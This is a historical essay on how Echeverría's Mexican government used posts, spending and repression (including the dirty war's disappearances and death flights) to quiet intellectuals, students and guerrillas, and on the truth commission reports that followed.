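Benítez based his argument on a comparison with the rest of Latin America. He thought that the United States would welcome a Brazilian-style military regime in Mexico and that business leaders in Monterrey were already defying the government. He saw the fall of Salvador Allende, Chile's elected socialist president, as proof. He concluded that writers should support whatever the government did well, while remaining critical and watchful.

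Fuentes argued in *Plural* in August 1972 that only a strong state could resist American economic power and redistribute income, and that it would be strong only if its citizens were free. He therefore had to explain the killings of 10 June. He believed that reactionaries had set a trap for Echeverría to discredit his democratic opening, but he conceded that almost nobody would accept this. He still criticized the state in practice, and that February he had turned down a literary prize to protest police brutality at the University of Sinaloa.

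Gabriel Zaid, a poet and engineer, had already replied to the "historical crime" in a single sentence: "The only historical criminal is Luis Echeverría." He sent it to *La Cultura en México*, which did not print it. Accounts differ on who stopped it. An essay in the magazine *Letras Libres* (2016) blames Benítez. Krauze says he was at the home of the critic Carlos Monsiváis when Zaid telephoned, and that Monsiváis, embarrassed, told Zaid that Pagés, the director, had refused. But Krauze dates the call to the summer of 1971, about a year too early. Both accounts attribute the decision to an editor, and neither mentions a government order.

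Zaid then answered Fuentes in an open letter in *Plural*. He objected that Fuentes was using his international prestige to strengthen the president when Mexico needed people independent of him. Writers, he argued, owed their loyalty to their readers. If Fuentes really was Echeverría's friend, Zaid wrote, he could do him a greater service in private, by convincing him that 10 June was the public test of whether he believed Mexicans were ready for democracy.

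These two positions differ on how likely a coup was, as well as on principle. If one was likely and Echeverría was the main obstacle to it, Fuentes's support made sense even after the killings. If the danger was remote, he was lending his name to the man who had most to gain from people's fear of it. American diplomats did report conservatives plotting against Echeverría in June 1971, so the fear had some basis. But the government punished no one for the attack, which makes it hard to see Echeverría as its victim.

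*Plural* published a wider discussion in October 1972. Paz argued that a citizen could take sides, but that a writer had to stay on the margins of the state, the parties and every orthodoxy. The writer José Emilio Pacheco said that students, who had suffered the attacks of 1968 and 1971, were turning against the writers whose reputations they had made, because those writers supported the president. This made the recruits less useful to the president, since they could help him with young readers only as long as those readers trusted them. Fuentes, who became ambassador to France in 1975, replied to Zaid that condemning Echeverría for having been Díaz Ordaz's interior minister resembled the Christian idea of original sin.

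King sees the embassy as following from the political position Fuentes had held for years, not as a reward. He is probably right, since Fuentes had supported the president in print three years before he got the post. But the reason hardly mattered to the government, because an ambassador was unlikely to criticise the president who had sent him abroad.

### What it cost to criticise the president

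The historian Daniel Cosío Villegas received both favours and threats. He wrote more than two hundred articles on Mexican politics for *Excélsior* over seven years, and at first he believed that Echeverría wanted to open up the system. When his typewriter broke, the president's office sent him an electric one, as he told his readers. Echeverría also invited him to lunch and came to lunch at his house.

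As Cosío Villegas's columns grew sharper, about 50,000 copies of a libellous booklet called *Danny, el sobrino del Tío Sam* ("Danny, Uncle Sam's nephew") began to circulate. Everyone assumed that the government had paid for it. He also sensed that the police were interested in his conversations. He wrote to the president's secretary, Fausto Zapata, to cancel a lunch and say that he would stop writing and prepare to leave the country. He changed his mind, and in April 1974 he complained in *Plural* that writers were being paid with public money to attack independent ones.

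At their last lunch, Echeverría rebuked Paz for criticising the government after a lifetime as one of its officials. As Paz later recalled, he believed that intellectuals who took power stopped being intellectuals, because they replaced criticism with ideology. The newspaper editor Julio Scherer, who was also there, remembered that Echeverría could see no essential difference between intellectuals in government and those who criticised it. This exchange is the clearest statement of what Echeverría expected in return for government posts. He seems to have thought that anyone who had lived on a public salary owed the government support, even after leaving the post.

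A few weeks later Cosío Villegas published *El estilo personal de gobernar*, in which he wrote that Echeverría was capable only of monologue, not dialogue. He offered the president a right of reply and got no answer. He went on writing for *Plural* until he died in March 1976. Security agents had tortured the photographer Armando Salgado in 1971 over an interview with a guerrilla, and the contrast suggests that fame gave critics a good deal of protection.

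In September 1975 Zaid compared the Mexican state to a large corporation that traded in obedience. Even the possibility of being independent became a commodity, he wrote, "an option one charges for not exercising". On this account a person had to be capable of opposition before the government would reward him for refraining from it. That helps explain why Fuentes was given an embassy, while the 80 students who wrote humbly to the president may have got nothing. This arrangement also gave ambitious people a reason to criticise the government for a while before making terms with it.

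### The removal of *Excélsior*'s editors

In 1972 Zaid thought *Excélsior* was doing more for democracy than all the political parties put together. Julio Scherer, whom Echeverría's wife called "our great friend", had run the paper since 1968. According to Cosío Villegas, Scherer's team brought in new contributors, gave them more freedom and paid them better. Poniatowska credits the paper with criticising senior officials and even the president, and with covering labour disputes and peasants' complaints that other news media ignored. It did so despite a boycott by the large department stores.

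*Excélsior* belonged to a cooperative of its workers. On 8 July 1976, with less than five months of Echeverría's term left, a general assembly expelled Scherer and accused him of misusing the company's funds, according to Burkholder de la Rosa (2010). Other journalists left with him.

How far the government arranged this is still uncertain. In the memoir *Tiempos del unomásuno*, Huchim (2011), a journalist from one of the newspapers that followed, calls it an orchestrated coup. The reference entry *Scherer García, Julio (1926–)* reports only that some people believed the government had manipulated the members who forced him out. Burkholder de la Rosa, in *Construyendo una nueva relación con el Estado*, warns that Mexican journalists have turned the affair into a heroic story of reformers against a frightened government.

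A 2016 essay in Letras Libres gives three causes for Scherer's expulsion. The cooperative had rival factions, Scherer and his small editorial elite had become isolated from the other members, and the government urgently wanted to curb critical reporting in a year of rumours about a coup and about Echeverría staying in power. The essay argues that Scherer could have found the votes to stop the rebels, whom he had promoted. This explanation is more convincing than a plot alone. Echeverría had a motive, and officials may well have encouraged the rebels, but the rebels could not have won the vote so easily if the staff had backed their editor. Working through the cooperative also let the government present the expulsion as the workers' own decision.

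The vote also ended Paz's *Plural*. *La herejía de Octavio Paz* (Letras Libres, 2011) reports that *Excélsior* had paid for the whole magazine, so the writers who insisted most on their independence from the state had depended on one newspaper's money. Paz's next magazine, *Vuelta*, had to find private advertisers. Another group of journalists founded the daily *unomásuno*. Scherer started the weekly *Proceso* in November 1976, the last month of Echeverría's term, and it later printed some of the most damaging disclosures about Tlatelolco and June 1971.

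## What happened to those who took up arms?

Guerrillas whom the government captured in the mid-1970s often disappeared, while the editors expelled by *Excélsior*'s cooperative in July 1976 were publishing again within months. *Undeniable Truths* (2024), one of two reports by the truth commission's Mechanism for Truth and Historical Clarification (MEH), lists more than a thousand people who disappeared after state agents detained them between 1965 and 1990.

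### Guerrillas before 1968

On 23 September 1965, after years of fruitless petitions for land, a small group of teachers, students and peasants attacked the army barracks at Madera, in the northern state of Chihuahua. Soldiers killed most of them, including their leader, a schoolteacher named Arturo Gámiz. *Undeniable Truths* dates the start of Mexico's counterinsurgency to this attack. In its account, the army and the civilian security agencies began to reorganise around the Cold War idea of an "internal enemy", which treated domestic opponents as a threat to national security.

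Guerrero, a poor and mountainous state on the Pacific coast, had the strongest rural guerrilla groups. Both of their leaders were schoolteachers who had tried legal protest first. Genaro Vázquez's Guerrero Civic Association helped bring down an unpopular governor in 1961, after troops had fired on protesters in the state capital, and then ran candidates in the 1962 local elections. The PRI won amid accusations of fraud, and at the end of that year security forces shot at the association's supporters in Iguala. Vázquez went into hiding and was later imprisoned. Armed followers freed him in April 1968, and he led a guerrilla group in the mountains. In November 1971 the group kidnapped Jaime Castrejón, a businessman and rector of the state university. It released him in exchange for a ransom and the freedom of nine prisoners, whom the government flew to Cuba. Vázquez died in February 1972 after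 a car crash, though many supporters never believed that the crash had killed him.

Lucio Cabañas, who had trained at the rural teachers' college of Ayotzinapa, was addressing a protest in Atoyac in May 1967 when police fired on it and killed several people. He escaped into the hills and founded the Party of the Poor, whose armed wing ambushed army convoys in 1972. In May 1974 Rubén Figueroa, a PRI senator who was about to become governor, went into the mountains to negotiate, and Cabañas held him for ransom. The army freed Figueroa that September and killed Cabañas in December.

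### Students in the League

The urban groups recruited mainly students and recent graduates. In March 1973 several of them merged in Guadalajara to form the 23 September Communist League, named after the date of the Madera attack. Some founders came from the Communist Party's youth wing, others from Catholic student circles in Monterrey, and others from student groups in Guadalajara and Sinaloa that had been fighting the police and rival gangs. Police arrested one member, a Monterrey medical student named Jesús Piedra Ibarra, in April 1975, and his family never saw him again.

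The government bargained with the armed groups at first. In May 1973, when a smaller group in Guadalajara seized the American consul general, Terrance Leonhardy, the government flew thirty prisoners to Cuba to get him back. That September, members of the League tried to kidnap Eugenio Garza Sada, Monterrey's leading industrialist, and killed him in the gunfight. At his funeral a businessman publicly blamed the government for allowing such attacks. In October the League kidnapped Fernando Aranguren, a Guadalajara businessman, and demanded that the government release prisoners. This time the government refused, and the kidnappers killed him. Officials probably thought that exchanging prisoners would encourage more kidnappings, and after Garza Sada's death they also had to worry about business leaders who already distrusted Echeverría.

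### How far 1968 and 1971 drove people to arms

Some Mexicans had taken up arms before 1968, but the repression of the student movement led many more to do so, according to *Fue el Estado (1965-1990)* (2024), the report by the second team of the Mecanismo para la Verdad y el Esclarecimiento Histórico (MEH). The report argues that the guerrillas arose because the state had closed off peaceful ways for peasants, workers and students to press their demands, and that foreign influence or ideology alone does not explain them. *Undeniable Truths* puts this more strongly and concludes that the guerrillas' violence was a response to the state's repression "and not the other way around".

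This explanation fits Guerrero well, but Tlatelolco had little to do with the armed revolt there. Vázquez had been organising for about a decade by 1968, and Cabañas fled to the hills more than a year before the Tlatelolco shooting. Local police and soldiers had fired on their followers, and both men would probably have fought even without a student movement in the capital.

The case that the attacks of 1968 and June 1971 led people to take up arms is stronger in the cities. *Undeniable Truths* says that many armed groups emerged after 1973, by which time students had seen two peaceful gatherings end in gunfire. But much of the League's membership came from Monterrey, Guadalajara and Sinaloa, where students had their own local conflicts, and its founders named it after Madera, not Tlatelolco. Hundreds of thousands of students also knew about both attacks and never joined an armed group. The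 attacks can explain why some students gave up on legal politics, but friends, local leaders and political beliefs must have strongly influenced which of them took up arms.

The claim that one side was responding to the other is also too simple. The Madera guerrillas attacked a barracks, and the security forces then changed their methods. *Undeniable Truths* itself describes a spiral in which insurgent attacks gave the authorities a reason to intensify repression and a way to justify it. Both teams relied heavily on survivors and relatives, who are the best witnesses to what the security forces did but are less reliable on why people joined armed groups, because they were explaining decisions that they or their relatives had made about fifty years earlier.

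### Detention, torture and the flights

The DFS spied on the urban groups and hunted their members, while the army did most of this in Guerrero. *El Estado mexicano y la Comisión para la Verdad (2021-2024)* (Marroquín Pineda, 2025), a study of the truth commission and the government's response to it, lists eleven plans and operations that the commission documented. They include Operation Galeana, against the student movement, and the Atoyac plan, against Cabañas's brigade. The DFS carried out another, *Rosa de los Vientos* ("Compass Rose"), against the League in the capital and seven states. An essay in Portside places that plan in the late 1970s, after Echeverría had left office. According to *Undeniable Truths*, agents arbitrarily detained 23 people under the plan in Sinaloa alone, and seven of them disappeared.

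The best-known unit was the Special Brigade, which Mexicans call the White Brigade. From 1976 it brought together soldiers, DFS agents and other policemen, and it was based at Military Camp No. 1, where the army had held the CNH's leaders in 1968. *Fue el Estado* describes the brigade as part of the DFS. Aristegui Noticias' *El Ejército reconoce que la Guerra Sucia fue “completamente ilegal”* (2026), an investigation of the military prosecutors' files, describes it as a paramilitary group made up essentially of soldiers. The difference affects which ministry is to blame, because the DFS belonged to Gobernación and the soldiers to the defence ministry. *Fue el Estado* adds that the brigade and similar units came to specialise in criminal techniques and used them against many kinds of dissidents, not only guerrillas.

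Agents typically arrested people without a warrant, took them to a secret site and tortured them, often sexually. *Undeniable Truths* identifies several of these sites, including army bases in Acapulco, Chilpancingo and Culiacán, the old DFS headquarters in Mexico City's Roma district, and a building of the capital's police. Some prisoners later reappeared in an ordinary jail or at home, and the MEH teams call these cases transitory forced disappearances. In a full *forced disappearance*, agents seize a person and the authorities then deny holding them or conceal what became of them. Families could not bury the person or learn whom to accuse, and often did not know whether to keep looking.

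In Guerrero, some prisoners were executed at the Pie de la Cuesta air base near Acapulco, put in sacks, loaded onto an air force plane and dropped into the Pacific, according to an indictment by military prosecutors quoted by Aristegui Noticias. *Undeniable Truths* dates these "death flights" to 1971–1980 and attributes them to an army intelligence group under Colonel Francisco Quirós Hermosillo, working with Mario Arturo Acosta Chaparro, the police commander in Guerrero. The prosecutors blamed the same two men but assigned the flights to the White Brigade, which did not exist when the flights began. The intelligence group is therefore more likely to have carried out the early ones.

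Nobody knows how many people died this way. Aristegui Noticias writes of hundreds. In September 2002, prosecutors charged Quirós Hermosillo, Acosta Chaparro and Major Francisco Javier Barquín with killing "an undetermined number of persons", because the sea had destroyed the evidence. They called the White Brigade's tactics "completely illegal" in the indictment but named no superior officer, although the file contained documents and testimony that the men had acted on orders from above. VOA (2024) reports that the truth commission also relied on witnesses' recollections and leaked documents. Allier Montaño's team, which wrote *Undeniable Truths*, found a "Flight Index" in the papers of the Eureka Committee, an organisation of relatives of the disappeared. The index has information on who the missing people were and where agents held them, and may eventually help establish how many died.

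The attorney general's office has files on 244 cases with 478 victims, 91 per cent of them men. Marroquín Pineda reports that nearly half of the files concern Guerrero and about 15 per cent Mexico City, and that more than half of the abuses took place between 1974 and 1978. The prosecutors attribute 281 forced disappearances to the army alone and another 95 to several agencies acting together. These are only the cases that reached prosecutors, so they are better evidence of the pattern than of the total.

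In the war in Guerrero, repression extended beyond the guerrillas to the wider population. An operation called *Amistad* ("Friendship") aimed to concentrate the people of the Atoyac mountains in fewer places so that they could not help the guerrillas. Soldiers also restricted how much food villagers could carry home. In August 1974 they stopped a bus and removed Rosendo Radilla, a former mayor of Atoyac who had written ballads about Cabañas. They let his young son go, but Radilla never came back. A farmer in those mountains could disappear even if he stayed out of politics altogether, whereas a student in the cities who kept away from the armed groups was much safer, though not immune.

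### Roads and coffee money in Guerrero

While the army hunted Cabañas, the government spent money in the same mountains. It built roads, schools and clinics and extended the electricity supply. The Mexican Coffee Institute, a state agency, bought the growers' coffee and lent them money against the harvest. Conasupo, the food company that hired the former CNH delegate Luis Tomás Cervantes Cabeza de Vaca, bought maize and opened shops. Army doctors gave free consultations.

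This spending addressed a real grievance. Merchants in the region bought crops cheaply and lent money at high interest, and Cabañas had built much of his support by denouncing them. But the new roads also let army trucks reach villages that soldiers had reached on foot, and the money went to the guerrillas' neighbours rather than the guerrillas themselves. Taking a coffee loan does not seem to have protected anyone at an army checkpoint.

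It is very hard to tell how much the spending weakened Cabañas, because it reached the same villages in the same years as the soldiers. In 1974, after the government had been spending there for some time, he was still strong enough to hold Senator Figueroa prisoner for three months. The army killed Cabañas only after filling the mountains with troops to look for the senator. That suggests the troops mattered more, though by then villagers who had sold their coffee at a better price may have been less willing to feed his men.

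### The amnesty of 1978

The government made no general offer of amnesty to the guerrillas until it had largely defeated them. Rosario Ibarra had searched for her son, Jesús Piedra, in police stations and government offices, and had joined other families looking for missing relatives. Their organisation later became the Eureka Committee. On 28 August 1978, women from these families began a hunger strike at the cathedral in Mexico City. Days later Echeverría's successor, José López Portillo, announced an amnesty in his annual address, and the law took effect at the end of September.

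The law covered people facing charges of sedition, conspiracy or incitement to rebellion, and others who had committed crimes for political reasons as members of a group. It excluded those who had killed, wounded or kidnapped people or committed terrorism, unless the attorney general's office judged that they were no longer dangerous. Fugitives had ninety days to come forward and hand in their weapons. The League had supported itself by kidnapping and robbery, so many of its members depended on the attorney general's judgement, and officials could choose whom to forgive.

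The amnesty could not help anyone the government denied holding. In January 1979 the attorney general told the families that most of the people on their list had died in gunfights or were in hiding. Agents had seized one League member, Alicia de los Ríos Merino, in January 1978, nine months before the law. According to *Undeniable Truths*, the flights went on until 1980, so the government was pardoning some guerrillas while its own men were still secretly killing others. Soldiers and police gained nothing from the law because nobody had charged them.

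According to *Undeniable Truths*, a new electoral law of the same period drew opposition groups towards elections. But the reform did not protect members of opposition parties from the state's lethal force, according to *Fue el Estado*.

### Two reports from one commission

President Andrés Manuel López Obrador created the truth commission by decree in October 2021, after an agreement with survivors and victims' families. Its investigative body, the MEH, began with five commissioners. According to Marroquín Pineda, Aleida García Aguirre resigned in September 2022 because she thought the MEH would not be independent of the government. Early in 2023 the other four disagreed about which victims and which years to study. Eugenia Allier Montaño, who co-wrote the study of the students exiled in 1971, then worked separately from Abel Barrera Hernández, David Fernández Dávalos and Carlos Pérez Ricart,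 who produced *Fue el Estado*.

| | *Undeniable Truths* | *Fue el Estado* |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Allier Montaño | Barrera, Fernández and Pérez Ricart |
| Victims studied | Armed groups, students, union dissidents, relatives and human rights groups | Eleven other groups, including peasant and Indigenous communities, journalists and Guatemalan refugees |
| Testimony | 229 interviews in 14 states | More than 1,000 people in 23 states |
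| Length without annexes | 1,956 pages | 3,510 pages |
| Main count | 1,103 disappeared | 8,594 victims of 11 kinds of abuse |
| Alleged perpetrators | More than 2,200 officials and others involved in the repression | 591 named individuals |

The count of 1,103 covers one crime, and the team compiled it by merging lists from relatives and earlier inquiries. The count of 8,594 includes survivors of torture, arbitrary detention, sexual violence or exile. According to Schools for Chiapas' *More than Eight Thousand Victims during Dirty War*, it rises to 11,743 if a person is counted once for each kind of abuse, compared with an earlier official figure of 1,500 victims. Marroquín Pineda adds that the team could name only about 3,800 of the 8,594 and counted a further 123,034 people driven from their homes by violence. ABC News' *Mexico's truth commission reveals new evidence of ‘death flights’*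 breaks the figures down further, with 1,450 people killed and 517 disappeared.

The figures of 517 and 1,103 can both be correct, because the *Fue el Estado* team left the armed groups and the students to Allier Montaño. Adding them could count some people twice, since a peasant from Atoyac might appear in both. The list in *Undeniable Truths* is more useful for the generation of 1968, but it leaves out people whom the security forces shot in the open or tortured and released. There is no published figure for former student protesters among the dead and disappeared.

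*Fue el Estado* shows how far the methods spread. It records 46 massacres that nobody had previously reported, according to the National Security Archive (2024). English extracts, published as the Mechanism for Truth and Historical Clarification's *It Was the State (1965-1990)* (2024), include evidence that the military also used death flights against community leaders in Chiapas who opposed a hydroelectric plant. The team argues that national leaders set the policy but let each governor, police force and army commander decide who counted as an enemy, and that officials then used this freedom for private ends, including extortion. If so, many of the 8,594 were victims of a freedom that the government had granted to fight guerrillas, and not people whom the president wanted to silence.

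The government accepted only part of this. In its official summary of September 2024, it kept three of the eleven groups of victims and complained that the team had exceeded its mandate by covering recent years and abuses unconnected with counterinsurgency. The commissioners replied that the deputy interior minister, Arturo Medina Padilla, had "mutilated" their work and had resisted their findings on the army. Marroquín Pineda sides with them. The decree did limit the inquiry to 1965–1990, and the ministry published both reports in full as annexes. But most of what it cut from the summary concerned abuses in those years, so the mandate does not fully explain the cuts.

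### The army's files

Both teams depended on archives that the accused institutions controlled. In 2019, López Obrador ordered all agencies to hand over their records on political persecution. Until January of that year, staff of the intelligence service that succeeded the DFS had guarded the DFS papers in the national archive and decided what readers could see. According to Marroquín Pineda, the *Fue el Estado* team later found traces of missing documents and concluded that the service had removed some of them.

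The defence ministry was more obstructive. In 2022 it let the team's researchers look at the covers of files on its shelves. When they asked for particular files, staff told them the files did not exist, and then barred them from the shelves. Other files arrived with pages missing, censored or swapped. The army also withheld building plans for suspected detention sites, personnel records and permission to interview soldiers. The researchers withdrew in September 2023. The ICTJ's *Mexican Official Says Military Obstructs Probe into Human Rights Abuses* reports that a month later Alejandro Encinas, then deputy minister for human rights, said publicly that military officials had been hiding, altering and destroying documents. His account is hard to dismiss because he belonged to the government whose orders the army was ignoring. López Obrador either did not insist that the army cooperate or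 could not make it obey.

### Since the reports

In August 2024 a federal judge, Karla Macías Lovera, ordered prosecutors to treat Radilla's disappearance and similar cases as terrorism and to proceed against several soldiers, including a former defence minister. The interior and defence ministries and the attorney general's office appealed. In May 2025 the current defence minister presided over a ceremony honouring Hermenegildo Cuenca Díaz, who had held the post under Echeverría and signed orders to exterminate the guerrillas in Guerrero. By the autumn of 2025, Marroquín Pineda found, the reports had not led to the prosecution of any soldier, and President Claudia Sheinbaum had left them out of her first annual report.

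The families have had more success in the courts. Alicia de los Ríos Merino, who shares her name with her mother, the League member who disappeared in 1978, is one of the historians who wrote the government's anniversary book on the attack of 10 June 1971. She sued in November 2023 after the army refused her its files. An appeals court ordered the creation of a commission to open them, Laureles and Villaseñor reported in August 2026 in *Tribunal ordena crear comisión para transparentar archivos del Ejército*. The court wants the commission to be impartial and to include members of the national archive, according to El Sol de México's *Tribunal acusa opacidad de la Secretaría de Defensa en archivos*. If the army complies, it would no longer choose which documents to release.

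Eight days later Mexico's human rights commission issued recommendations on the disappearances, according to El Sol de México (*CNDH presenta recomendaciones por desapariciones de hace 75 años*). The commission's president, Rosario Piedra Ibarra, is Jesús Piedra's sister. On 2 October, the anniversary of Tlatelolco, Sheinbaum met with the Eureka Committee and agreed to follow up on its demands, according to *A 58 años de Tlatelolco, Sheinbaum recibe al Comité Eureka* (Sánchez Jiménez and Muñoz, 2026).

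On 15 October Sheinbaum said that the army had to answer the court. Sustaita (2026), in *Guerra Sucia*, reported that she announced three steps towards accepting the state's responsibility. The most important is formally recognizing forced disappearances, which her apology for Tlatelolco had not covered. In Crítica's *Sheinbaum pide a Sedena cumplir mandato judicial sobre archivos* (2026), she says the disappearances were "ordered from the highest spheres of power" and condemns them under five presidents, from Díaz Ordaz to Carlos Salinas, who left office in 1994. This goes well beyond the military prosecutors' theory that three officers acted alone. The other two steps appear to be the appointment of a new special prosecutor, Raúl Jiménez Vázquez, and work on the human rights commission's recommendations. Sheinbaum has given that work to Medina Padilla, whom the *Fue el Estado* commissioners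 accused of mutilating their report.

The search commission of Jalisco, the state where the League was founded, has also given families a report on 22 people who disappeared there during the dirty war, according to Meganoticias' *Dictamen busca esclarecer 22 desapariciones durante la Guerra Sucia en Jalisco*.

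## Did jobs, money and force together quiet the opposition?

The security forces had destroyed most of the armed groups by the time of the 1978 amnesty, but guerrillas had always been a small part of the opposition. According to Walker's *Radicales clasemedieros*, a study of left-wing students in the 1970s that draws on secret police reports, the 23 September League never had more than about 500 members. Any judgment of Echeverría's methods therefore depends mostly on how well they worked on the rest of the opposition.

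Echeverría had wanted a new direction to keep the support of the young. By the end of his term the opposition was fairly quiet, but he did not have much support.

### Students stopped marching

Students recovered from the attack of June 1971 within about a year. In 1972 and 1973 they campaigned at universities in Sinaloa, Puebla, Guerrero, Oaxaca and Chihuahua, and in several of UNAM's schools, for *cogobierno*, a share in running their own institutions. Alvarez Mendiola (1985), in *El movimiento estudiantil en la UNAM en la década setenta*, a sociology thesis that relies on the student groups' leaflets and newspapers, found that the movement declined whether students won or lost. Those who lost did not organise again, and where students won, the movement disappeared before they took up their new powers.

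By the end of 1974, small political groups had replaced the mass movement. After that, students turned out in large numbers only to support other groups, the university unions in 1975 and 1977 and the electricians in 1976. In 1984, Alvarez Mendiola was still asking why there was no solid student movement.

He blames pressure from the government and from UNAM's new rector, Guillermo Soberón, but he gives at least as much weight to the activists' own mistakes. The struggle committees had lost almost all contact with ordinary students and looked down on the academic demands those students cared about. The left-wing groups also fought one another, sometimes violently, and each blamed the others for every defeat. He does not list government jobs as a cause.

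Alvarez Mendiola took part in student politics, so he knew these quarrels firsthand, but an activist could not easily tell which ones the government had encouraged. In 1971 the government wanted to break the struggle committees and paid both friendly students and campus toughs, so it may have caused some of the divisions he describes.

Walker describes other students, moderates who wanted reform and were willing to deal with the government. They asked for more teachers, better salaries for them, school buses, books, calculators and grants, along with a say in budgets and courses. Echeverría's spending met many of these requests. On 25 June 1971, two weeks after the Halcones attacked the march, the secret police filed a university newspaper article in which a student said that the president seemed honest but that people would have to watch what he did. Walker concludes that the reforms appeased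 many students who had once demonstrated and drew some of them into the PRI. She notes that historians have hardly studied this rapprochement, so nobody can say how many students were appeased.

### The president at UNAM

On 14 March 1975 Echeverría went to UNAM to open the academic year. Casanova Cardiel (2025), in *UNAM*, an article for the visit's fiftieth anniversary, writes that the president had more or less invited himself. Soberón later recalled that the president's aides kept asking when the invitation would come, and that he pretended not to notice and warned them of the risk because feeling on campus was strongly against Echeverría.

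The Communist Party's leaders were more willing to receive Echeverría. They had agreed to a public dialogue and had chosen a student to speak, according to Alvarez Mendiola. But some of the party's students joined socialist groups in planning a confrontation. The audience heckled Echeverría over 1968 and 1971. He shouted back that they sounded like the youth of Mussolini and Hitler and were being manipulated by the CIA. As he left, students threw stones and bottles, and a stone cut his forehead.

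The accusation about the CIA was insincere. In *Briefing Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Inter-American Affairs*, addressed to Henry Kissinger, Rogers reports that Echeverría soon sent a personal emissary to the American ambassador's house. The emissary admitted that the CIA had played no part and called the charge "a political necessity". He explained that calling the students communists would only have made them saints in their own eyes. Echeverría had been a CIA informant in the 1960s, and the emissary said he was worried about allegations in a new book by Philip Agee, a former CIA officer.

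In 1968 the government blamed communists for the student movement and expected the public to believe it. By 1975 the president thought calling his critics communists would help them. This suggests that his critics had persuaded more people on campus than he had, even though students were no longer marching.

The hostility in one auditorium does not show what students in general thought, and organised groups had prepared the confrontation. But Soberón had no reason to exaggerate the hostility, since the president had been generous to his university. The incident did not revive the movement. Students were willing to jeer at the president when he visited, but they had no organisation that could bring a crowd into the Zócalo.

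### Unions and new parties

Some of the opposition moved from student assemblies into trade unions. UNAM's administrative workers went on strike in 1972, and its academics later formed a union. The two groups merged into a single union, STUNAM, on 27 March 1977, according to the union's own anniversary history (STUNAM 2012). Alvarez Mendiola thinks the workers' union helped to push students aside, because the university's authorities now had someone else to negotiate with and students were no longer the only group calling for democracy.

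The government had helped create this problem, because the lecturers, clerks and cleaners on the new campuses had a common employer and good reasons to organise. But a government can more easily tolerate a union that bargains over pay and contracts than a movement that demands the dismissal of police chiefs, and both the government and the unions had an interest in settling.

Others founded parties. In November 1971 a group of well-known critics, including Octavio Paz, Carlos Fuentes, Heberto Castillo, Demetrio Vallejo and Luis Tomás Cervantes Cabeza de Vaca, met several times to discuss starting one. According to Walker, they argued over whether the democratic opening was sincere but decided to take advantage of it anyway. Student leaders admitted that students were tired of being used by political groups. A shoemaker told the intellectuals to put aside their vanity and treat workers and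 peasants as equals.

Paz and Fuentes dropped out, and Castillo and Vallejo went ahead with their Mexican Workers' Party. Within four years Fuentes was an ambassador and Cervantes was working for the state food company. Echeverría had some of his allies set up a Socialist Workers' Party, whose name was similar enough to confuse many people. Trotskyists founded another party in 1976.

These parties were small and the government still controlled the elections, but their existence shows the limits of what Echeverría achieved. He had recruited some of the critics in those meetings, while the people most determined to build an organisation outside the PRI had done so. Rodríguez Díaz (2011), in *Por la voluntad o por la fuerza*, an essay on the reforms of the 1970s, describes the electoral reform that followed in 1977 as preventive. The country's rulers feared that people with no legal outlet might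 turn to violence, and wanted them to take part in politics where the government could manage them.

### What it cost

According to Country Studies, the public sector's foreign debt rose by 450 per cent during Echeverría's six-year term, to 19.6 billion dollars. That implies a debt of about 3.6 billion when he took office and an increase of some 16 billion under his government. Prices rose quickly and investors moved money abroad. In August 1976 the government devalued the peso for the first time since 1954.

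Courting students can account for only a small part of this. UNAM's 1976 budget, the highest of the term, was 3,580 million pesos, or about 286 million dollars at the old rate of 12.5 pesos to the dollar. Six years at that level would total 1.7 billion dollars. UNAM received 62 per cent of the federal subsidy to public universities in 1976, so adding the others in proportion would bring the total to about 2.8 billion. This is a large overestimate of what courting students cost, because budgets were much lower at the start of the term and any government would have paid for most of the spending.

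The cost of government posts is harder to estimate, since nobody knows how many went to people the government wanted to win over. The government spent larger sums on other things, including a steel complex in Michoacán that cost a billion dollars. It also subsidised farm credit, built rural schools and clinics, and bought out the private owners of hundreds of companies. Some of this spending was patronage too, but it was aimed mainly at peasants and organised workers, whom the PRI had always looked after.

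The government borrowed so much partly because it could not raise taxes. Loaeza (1989), in *México 1968*, points out that Mexico had one of the lightest tax burdens in the world and that business opposition defeated a tax reform in 1972. The question of how to fund public spending had already come up under Díaz Ordaz in the mid-1960s. Another president would probably have borrowed too, though perhaps not as much.

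The indirect cost of co-optation may have been greater than the direct cost. Echeverría tried to win over the young and the left partly by talking like them, and Rodríguez Díaz writes that the new approach "convinced very few and frightened many". Businessmen were among those frightened. Country Studies blames the president's attacks on business, and his refusal to protect landowners from squatters, for discouraging investment. It is impossible to say how much of the capital flight came from his language and how much from an overvalued peso that investors could see would fall. Inflation then reduced the real value of wages for the people the spending was meant to please.

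### Historians' verdicts

Shapira's *Mexico* (1977), written just after Echeverría left office, traces a great many of his political initiatives to the student protest of 1968. On this view, the students influenced later government policy even though their strike failed. This does not show whether the initiatives achieved what the government wanted.

Walker's evidence supports the view that Echeverría succeeded in dividing the generation. He used an existing split to draw moderates back towards the party, and radicals resented this because it left them with fewer student supporters. But she calls the common ground between the PRI and the moderates neither stable nor general, and she refuses to treat the moderates as sell-outs. Many of them had wanted better schools and a government that obeyed the constitution, and they accepted what they could get.

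Loaeza thinks the attempt to neutralise the movement strengthened the change behind it. Before 1968 the regime had relied on most Mexicans staying out of politics. Echeverría's concessions to the middle classes confirmed that the regime had to listen to them, and they accepted this influence without promising loyalty. The concessions came at the expense of workers and peasants, on whom the PRI had traditionally depended. Loaeza sees a continuous line from these concessions to the 1988 presidential election, when the opposition seriously threatened the ruling party's hold on power.

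Rodríguez Díaz agrees that the middle classes felt no debt to the governments that had made them prosperous. He adds that Echeverría meant official self-criticism to disarm his critics, but it set off far more criticism than he had expected. Insulting the president in the Zócalo had been shocking in August 1968, but by the end of the 1970s Mexicans were mocking the president in books, newspapers, bars and popular theatres.

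Loaeza and Walker can both be right, because they are judging different periods. A policy that kept moderates off the streets in 1973 could also have taught them to expect a government that answered to them, and they could have turned against that government when it ran out of money. Loaeza's argument is weakest on cause, because the middle classes were growing anyway. According to one estimate that Walker cites, they made up 22 per cent of the population in 1960, 29 per cent in 1970 and 33 per cent in 1980. Loaeza concedes that economic growth may explain their new influence. She was also writing a year after the 1988 election, when it was tempting to see everything since 1968 as leading up to it, and her case rests on interpretation rather than measurements of opinion. If Echeverría began the PRI's loss of control, the process was very slow, since the party kept the presidency for another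 twelve years after that election.

### Patronage, fear or fatigue

Jobs and money are only one possible reason why students went quiet. Another is that they graduated. Someone who entered university in 1968 would normally have left by the mid-1970s, and most of those who heckled Echeverría in 1975 had been schoolchildren when the army fired on the crowd at Tlatelolco. Posts for the leaders of 1968 could not have bought off these younger students, except by showing them what a career in government might offer.

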